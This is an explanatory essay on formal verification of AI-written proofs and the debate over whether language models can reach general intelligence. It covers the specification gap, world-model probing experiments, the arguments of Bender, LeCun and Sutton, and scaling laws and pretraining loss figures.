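On an easy task, where the model is right 90% of the time, about 0.1% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. That share rises to about 8% when the model is right 10% of the time, and to about half when it is right 1% of the time. The verifier is the same in all three cases, so testing it on easy tasks can be misleading about how well it will work on hard ones.

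Test suites for software are imperfect in this way, since they try only some of the possible inputs. Proof checkers come much closer to the ideal. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. In proof systems such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel does this checking. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if they hallucinate. The checker will reject an invalid proof, and the model can try again.

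### Proofs about real software

A theorem can also be about a computer program. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), work of a kind that used to take experts years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on automatically generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 existing tests into claims to prove. Each claim is that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them, over a few weeks.

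OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs total about 180 million lines, far more than any person could read. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

Each proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The guarantee depends on the kernel and the statement it checks, so nobody needs to know how often Claude makes mistakes. A fallible, probabilistic model has therefore produced a kind of evidence that even the strictest safety engineers accept.

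The guarantee applies only to programs that run a single thread of instructions on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. According to OpenNET, it doesn't cover problems caused by multiple threads, code that loads while the program runs, or faulty hardware. A library that read every file incorrectly could also satisfy such a theorem, unless the original fuzz test checked the result.

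### The specification gap

Before anyone can prove that a program is correct, someone has to write a specification that states exactly what "correct" means. A proof checker can't check whether the specification describes what people wanted.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires that the result not be negative. The checker therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A better specification would require that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger.

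A specification can also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems with an existing method that uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one standard set of problems, but 94.7% of those it accepted did not state what the result should be. Dafny had checked other things, such as whether the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs linked their proof to a separate definition of the task. Many of the others may still have been correct, and the method's designers never intended it to prove general correctness. But anyone who saw only the 99.1% figure would probably think the proofs established much more than they did.

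Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system that rejects any program whose proof has no such link. Of the programs it accepted, 11% on one set of problems and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. A faulty specification is the most likely explanation, although a failed test alone does not prove it.

People make these mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

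In mathematics the gap is often small, because experts already agree on what a famous theorem states. When Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main community library. Most commercial software has no agreed statement to compare with. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but the evidence from Dafny and CLEVER supports their argument.

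This objection weakens Kleppmann's case for proofs but doesn't refute it. A specification is often much shorter than the program, so a person can read it more carefully. Developers can also test whether the specification rejects wrong answers. If a specification for finding the largest number in a list accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, it is missing a requirement.

For complex systems, developers can compare the specification with the actual system. OpenNET describes a related experiment in which Anthropic had AI write an interpreter for part of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The new interpreter behaved the same as the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases. This testing was needed because the proof only showed that the interpreter follows the description, not how well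 the description matches Python.

### Tasks without a verifier

For many tasks, even in software, nobody knows how to write a verifier. A crash is easy to detect automatically, but a program that shows one customer another customer's invoices may run smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such faults, called logic bugs, break rules that the developers took for granted and often never wrote down, so automated tools rarely detect them. Hillel Wayne argues more generally in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that people must specify a property before they can verify it. Wayne teaches and promotes TLA+, a language for checking the designs of complex systems, but thinks it is nonsense that such methods will solve the problem of AI-written software once and for all.

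Much high-stakes work is even harder to check. No program can certify that a patient with chest pain may safely stay at home, and a mistake may come to light too late to help the patient. Voting offers little protection if the model misjudges a certain kind of case every time.

Engineers reply that a partial check is still useful. Software can check that every case cited in a legal brief exists and that every quotation appears in the cited decision. This would catch fabrications like many of those in Damien Charlotin's database. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the cases support the argument, but would have more time to do so.

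Where no such check exists, developers often ask a second model to judge the first one's work. This works less well when the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and the judge catches 80% of them, leaving 20. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model in half of the 100 cases, it catches none of those and 80% of the rest, leaving 60. The computer scientist Vishal Sikka goes further, arguing on mathematical grounds that agents cannot check other agents' work on sufficiently complex tasks.

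A judge can work from different information than the model it checks. Developers can use another company's model as the judge, give it the source documents, or ask it narrower questions, such as whether a dose in a summary matches the dose in the patient's record. They can also measure its performance by planting errors and counting how many it catches. But they can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, so a judge that catches every planted error may still miss unexpected ones.

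## The view that predicting text cannot become intelligence

Many AI researchers have doubted that bigger language models would lead to general intelligence. For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They answered before the results of 2026, such as Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so their views may have changed.

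The skeptics also disagree about what is missing. Some argue that text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. Others argue that text contains too little about the physical world, or that an intelligent system must keep learning after training. One group of cognitive scientists claims to have proved that no feasible method could learn human-like thinking from data.

### The octopus

The best-known argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They call anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. Understanding a sentence means getting from its form to that intention. They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict text. The training data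 contains forms but not the intentions or objects that go with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

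The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in reply to similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus fails because a useful answer depends on knowing what sticks and bears are like. When Bender and Koller gave A's request to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

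A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. Suppose a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does with its inputs. Bender and Koller think it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program and report the result, because the code alone does not specify what the commands do.

The doubtful step is the claim that a learner who sees only forms can learn nothing beyond them. Someone given a table of the distances between a hundred towns, with the towns numbered instead of named, could draw an accurate map. They wouldn't know which country the map showed or which way was north, but they could work out a distance that was missing from the table. Text may likewise contain enough information about how things relate for a learner to recover much of the world's structure, even if nothing connects the word "coconut" to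 actual coconuts.

Bender and Koller underestimated how far a text predictor could get. They argued that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", as a reader points out in a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay about this debate. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text and introduced the same year, could add two-digit numbers. But arithmetic is a favorable case, because a number, unlike a physical object such as a coconut, is defined almost entirely by its relations to other numbers.

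Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training data connected text to something else, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and from the results of running the code they write, so Bender and Koller's conclusion does not automatically apply to them.

### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" made the argument famous. It comes from the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

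People have since used the phrase for very different claims, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven of them. One is that a model only records which words tend to follow which. That was true of the simple predictive programs of 2010 but is false of a modern network. Another is that giving reasons is a social practice, open only to speakers whom others can hold responsible for what they say. No test result could refute this, because it concerns the status people grant to a speaker. The essay objects that a critic who loses the argument over one of these claims can move to another without admitting it.

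Mitchell narrowed the claim in March 2026 in a blog post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". She explained that the phrase described language models, not every AI system that developers build with them, and that these models are not designed to repeat their training text word for word. She still thinks the comparison is a useful warning, because people associate fluent language with intelligence and too easily infer a mind behind it. According to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies that exists or is close to existing.

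With Mitchell's clarification, the slogan applies to a bare next-token predictor. It doesn't settle what a chatbot can do after reinforcement training and with access to a search engine, or the factual question of whether anything inside the predictor corresponds to the world that the text describes.

### A robot on a grid

Researchers can investigate this by training a small network on text about a tiny world whose rules they know. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes such an experiment, with a robot that moves around an 8×8 grid with obstacles. Each of the 500,000 training examples was text showing five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The programs had six to ten commands, such as "move" and "turnRight". The text never showed where the robot was between commands.

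For the first half of its training, the network mostly babbled. It then learned to write varied, realistic-looking programs, though few of them worked. Its success rate on new tasks climbed from 25% to over 90% only in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard then trained a separate, much smaller program, called a probe, to read the network's internal numbers as the network wrote and identify the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle blocked its way. The best probe was about 82% accurate, and accuracy rose as the network got better at the task during its training.

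However, the network may have stored only a list of commands, and the probe may have learned to work out the robot's movements from that list. To check, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, so that "turnRight" moved the robot forward, for example, and trained new probes to track the robot under the altered rules. If the network had stored only the commands, the new probes would have been about as accurate as the original ones. But accuracy fell from 79% to 67% for a medium-sized probe and from 82% to 76% for the largest, so the network's internal numbers matched the real rules better than the altered ones. The smaller fall for the largest probe suggests that a powerful probe can work out some of the movements itself.

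This is good evidence against the idea that predicting text can only produce surface patterns. It doesn't refute the octopus argument as Bender and Koller stated it, because the before-and-after grids show what each program does, and their Java example excludes that information. They had conceded that examples of what programs do might teach meaning, but only to a learner whose developers had built it to recognize and interpret them. Jin and Rinard's network wasn't built that way, and it learned to use the examples from next-token prediction alone.

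### A taxi in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a more discouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a list of turns. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

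They also trained a network on random routes through the city and drew a map based on the directions it gave. The map contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

A network can choose legal turns almost every time without having learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the game Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that tracks its location correctly should allow the same turns after either route. The network trained on wandering passed this test only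 about half the time.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks and found that the one trained on wandering did contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal numbers when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. When they edited those numbers to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the turn that was right for the new location.

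This network failed because it stopped tracking its location correctly. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its internal space, so on long, unusual trips the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

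The network trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measurements:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identifiable at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Street connections that a probe could recover | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Trips completed despite frequent forced detours | 0% | 63.1% |

So the network that found the shortest routes lacked a good map. Shortest routes use a limited set of turns, and a network can predict them from patterns that work for those turns. Wandering takes the taxi down the streets in many different orders, which makes a map more useful for prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the second network was larger and had about 40 times as much training text. But a third network, as large as the second and trained on slightly varied shortest routes, also had a poor map.

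In a related experiment, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by Vafa and others, a network learned to predict planets' orbits accurately, but its predictions of the forces on the planets implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Failing to find Newton's law would not be a serious fault in itself, since Johannes Kepler described the orbits well without it. But the implied law also changed from one part of the data to another, which suggests that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

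The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a middle position that fits these results. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, an article in Communications of the ACM, he describes the models as having partial hypotheses about how some parts of the world work, alongside shallower statistical shortcuts. The experiments show that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model of the world, but that a network can also predict well without one. They used small networks in simple worlds with fixed rules, so we cannot infer from them how much of a large chatbot's knowledge is of either kind.

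### Too little about the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models are a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence, though he accepts that they are useful and have superhuman knowledge of what people have written. He made this case in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, which The Decoder reported.

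LeCun bases part of his argument on how much data people and models learn from. A large language model may learn from 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, about 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes alone. (At the article's rate for the optic nerve, 20 megabytes per second, the total would be closer to 10¹⁵, which would strengthen his point.) Within months, a child learns that objects fall and that they still exist when out of sight. Yet no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher as a person can, LeCun said.

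But raw bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what reaches the eye is the same as it was a moment earlier. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still become intelligent. LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world through touch and movement, but that would mean the number of bytes is not what matters.

His other argument concerns prediction itself. A model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list every possible next second of a video. Suppose a pedestrian may step left or right. A network that tries to predict each pixel with the smallest average error will produce a blurred mixture of the two. It also has to predict details that don't matter, such as the movement of every leaf behind the pedestrian. (LeCun has a separate objection to generating text one token at a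 time, based on a formula for how errors accumulate.)

He proposes an alternative called JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts an abstract description of the future. A network called an encoder, $E$, turns what the camera sees now, $x$, into a list of numbers, and does the same for what it sees a moment later, $y$. A second network, $P$, tries to predict the later list from the earlier one. In a simple version, training reduces the distance between the prediction and the result:

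$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can omit the leaves from its description, so the system need not predict them. If a glass slides off a table, the system can predict that the glass will fall and break without predicting the shape of each splinter. The designers do have to prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same description, because the predictions would then always be perfect even though the system had learned nothing.

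Brown replied that a simple objective can have complex results, just as evolution produced complex organisms by favoring those that left more offspring. He pointed out that language models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This is a good answer to the claim that text prediction produces only imitation, but a weaker one to LeCun's argument, which is strongest for physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Someone who uses "general intelligence" to mean the thinking that people can do at a desk might accept everything LeCun says about robots and still expect language models to achieve it.

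Abstract prediction may also supplement language models rather than replace them. Beckmann and colleagues tested a taxi network that learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, an idea similar to LeCun's. A probe could recover 94.8% of the street connections from it, compared with 81.9% for a network of the same size that predicted only turns. That supports LeCun's view that the training objective matters. But the extra objective improved navigation only slightly, raising the share of trips completed with forced detours from 77.5% to 78.5%.

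LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years to continue this research at his own company, which would partner with Meta. As of late 2026, the most capable general-purpose systems are still built on language models, and no system built on JEPA yet has a comparable range of abilities.

### No learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that language models lack a goal, which he considers more basic than knowledge of physics. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals. An animal learns by trying something and seeing what happens, while a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if it acted. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next word as a real goal, because it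 changes nothing in the outside world. The model also doesn't learn from its mistakes once people start using it, because its stored numbers no longer change.

Developers have partly answered the complaint about goals by using reinforcement training, which rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests. Google's AlphaProof learned to write formal proofs from a proof checker that accepted or rejected its attempts. These models learn from the consequences of their outputs, but they do so in the laboratory and normally stop before customers use them.

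Memory partly fills this gap. Suppose an accounting agent learns on Monday that invoices over $10,000 need two signatures. Its stored numbers don't change, so by itself it would forget the rule by Tuesday. But the software around it can save the rule in a file and add it to the next day's prompt. Models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. GPT-3 could already do this.

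Notes work well for a rule that fits in a sentence, but less well for a skill. An accountant who has seen ten thousand invoices may sense that one looks wrong without being able to write down why. Saving all ten thousand invoices would eventually fill the prompt, and a summary might leave out the pattern that mattered.

Some researchers therefore let the stored numbers change during use. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* concludes that the inability to learn after training is now an engineering limitation, not a fundamental one. A reader doubted that the research it cites addresses this problem and suggested Titans, Nested Learning and E2E-TTT as better examples. In Titans, a Google design, one part of the network serves as a memory and adjusts itself as it reads. Such designs show that a transformer-based system can keep changing after training, but not that it could build up a career's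 worth of experience, which would also require keeping old skills while learning new ones.

Continued learning would also make reliability harder to establish, because each change to a model weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a model fixed even when they know how to let it learn.

After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but he still did well on intelligence tests, and few people would say that he had stopped being intelligent. However, he had spent 27 years learning from experience before the operation, and he could not have learned a new profession after it. If general intelligence includes learning new kinds of work, Sutton is right that a model that cannot change and has only notes to rely on has a real shortcoming, but this doesn't mean that predicting text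 was a bad way to begin.

### The claimed proof of intractability

All of these arguments depend on what future systems will do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues instead claim to prove mathematically that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it.

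Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and objects to it. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She must find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, that responds to situations in a human-like way a little more often than chance:

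$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, $B_s$ is the subset that would be human-like in situation $s$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. If even this undemanding task is intractable, achieving real human-like intelligence would seem hopeless.

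The proof shows that a fast solution to the engineer's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to determine which is true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could give it the labeled strings and test the program it found on new ones. If the program beat a coin flip, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, as theorists believe, there can be no fast learning method either.

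Guerzhoy objects that the proof switches tasks partway through. The engineer's method had to work on examples of human behavior, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, it has to work on labeled strings from almost any source, including ones designed to look random. A method could be excellent at the first task and useless at the second, because human behavior has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the sentences people write mostly follow a grammar.

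He shows the problem by replacing "human-like behavior" in the proof with other tasks. The proof doesn't depend on what the examples are about, so it would also imply that a computer cannot learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, by subject. Computers learned to do that more than a decade ago. The proof would even imply that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

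The proof does establish that no single method can quickly learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known for decades. Something similar is true of SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. No known method solves every case quickly, but cases are easy when each condition involves at most two variables. Showing that a particular case is hard requires examining that case.

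One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encryption, whose results no learner could predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work. Learning may be much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the test is unreasonable because another person would fail it too.

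A successful proof would have to describe human behavior precisely enough to show that its particular structure is hard to learn. It would also have to account for how a network's design can make it much better at learning some patterns than others. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like intelligence is learnable, only that the theorem leaves the question open.

### From "probabilistic" to "not intelligent"

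People often argue more simply that a language model cannot be intelligent because it only picks likely words. The use of chance alone is a poor reason for this conclusion, because brains are noisy too. A nerve cell may release its chemical signal on one occasion and fail to do so on the next, under what seem to be the same conditions. Removing chance doesn't add intelligence either. A program that always prints "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is deterministic, but it is wrong every time and isn't intelligent.

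The short argument therefore needs another premise. Bender and Koller's is that intelligence requires meaning and that text alone cannot provide it. This premise covers only systems that learn only from text, and the robot experiment casts doubt on its strictest form. Sutton's premise is that an intelligent system must keep learning from the results of its actions. A model that stays fixed after training does not do this, but whether that disqualifies it depends on how much of intelligence consists in learning. LeCun's premise is a prediction that text predictors will never learn enough about the physical world, which experiments could support or refute. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues would have supplied the strongest premise, but it does not work.

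All four premises would apply just as well to a model that always chose the most likely token, because none of them is about the random choice of words. LeCun's comes closest, since he objects to assigning probabilities to every possible future, but he is objecting to what the network has to predict.

Some researchers see randomness as an advantage. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that meaning cannot affect what a fully determined system does, and that unrepeatable behavior makes a machine more like a living thing. They suggest that language models may owe some of their abilities to small, unintended variations in their arithmetic. Their main evidence is that these variations became noticeable as the models improved. This evidence is weak because the models also became much larger over the same period. Karelin and colleagues also propose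 testing the idea by removing the randomness. If a system can still do the same things without it, the randomness was contributing nothing.

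## The view that current architectures can reach general intelligence

The physicist Adam Brown, who debated LeCun, thinks language models need more data and computing power rather than to be replaced. According to The Decoder, he sees no sign that their progress is leveling off. He also calls them the first real "model organism for intelligence", because researchers can freeze a network, rewind it and examine it state by state, which they can't do with a brain.

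Brown was defending neural networks that learn to predict the next token, but optimists usually mean such a network combined with reinforcement training, tools and memory. They expect these systems to reach general intelligence without another basic invention.

### Prediction and compression

The main theoretical argument for this view depends on a link between prediction and compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to compress, or equivalently predict, a very large body of data.

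To see why these are the same task, suppose that Ann wants to send Ben a long text in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible, and that both have the same language model. Before each token, both run the model on the text so far and get the same probabilities. Ann then sends just enough bits for Ben to identify the next token, using short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With a good coding method, a token of probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Ann's message therefore gets shorter as the model gets better at predicting the text.

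Compression also favors learning rules. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A network could in principle memorize the product of every pair, but a method for multiplying takes far less space to store and also works for pairs that never appeared in training.

Optimists extend this reasoning to ordinary text. People with goals and knowledge wrote it, often about physical events, so a model that represents those goals, knowledge and events can predict the text better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the criminal near the end. To predict the name, a model has to infer it from the clues. Brown likewise cites studies of networks' internals, which suggest that networks develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

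OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also thought of this training as compression, according to a report by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools to AI developers. The report connects the idea with Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method from the 1960s. The method bases its predictions on every program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. Solomonoff induction supports the claim that an ideal compressor would be an extremely good predictor, but it doesn't show how close a real network comes to that ideal.

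That is the weak point of the argument, because one of the Manhattan taxi networks in the previous section found the shortest routes without a good map. Optimists can reply that such shortcuts eventually run out, since a network that has learned all the easy patterns can only improve by learning what they miss. They can also point out that the network trained on wandering routes did learn the map. If they are right, it matters how much further prediction can improve and what that would require.

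### Scaling laws

Researchers measure prediction with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

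$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and if it gave a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. A loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct token.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls along smooth curves as developers increase computing power, data and the number of parameters (the network's adjustable stored numbers). In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

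$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor can't be sure whether a stranger really likes chocolate or tea. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which gives these (rounded) predictions:

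| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from network size | Extra loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Training the networks with 280 billion and 70 billion parameters takes roughly the same amount of computing, since the computing required is approximately proportional to $N \times D$. The smaller network does better because it is trained on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this by building the smaller network, and developers have since used a much larger share of their computing to train on more data.

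The network with 700 billion parameters needs 100 times as much computing as the one with 70 billion. It halves the extra loss above the floor and raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 14.4% to 16.3%. Both sides can therefore find support in the same formula, because improvement continues for as long as developers keep scaling, but each halving takes about 100 times as much computing as the one before.

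The exact numbers are not very reliable. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they got a floor of about 1.82, slightly above the total loss in the table's last row.

Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued for about four and a half years, better methods alone would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in computing.

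### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their losses. In November 2026, Pachocki released figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than most prose, so these losses are much lower than those in the previous table and we can't compare the two. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values:

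| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits to compress 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1,430 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1,310 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1,100 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 980–1,010 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the trend by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan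 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

Under Hoffmann's formula, if developers multiplied parameters and data by the same factor every year, each year's improvement would be smaller than the last. To achieve such an acceleration, OpenAI must have increased its computing much faster than before, found better methods, or done both.

The anonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing for about two years to scale up its pretraining (the initial training by prediction). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the pace should fall again once the company has caught up. The figures fit this reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,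 notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Mowshowitz also reports two doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't exclude it because the test set is small.

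According to Techkoll, the losses Anthropic published in December 2026 also seem to have fallen faster that year, though less clearly. Even if gw is right, the record counts against concluding from the flat years that pretraining was exhausted.

### Loss, ability and understanding

A skeptic can accept all these figures and still deny that they measure intelligence, because a model that predicts text better might only be better at seeming intelligent. LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that language models manipulate language and "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

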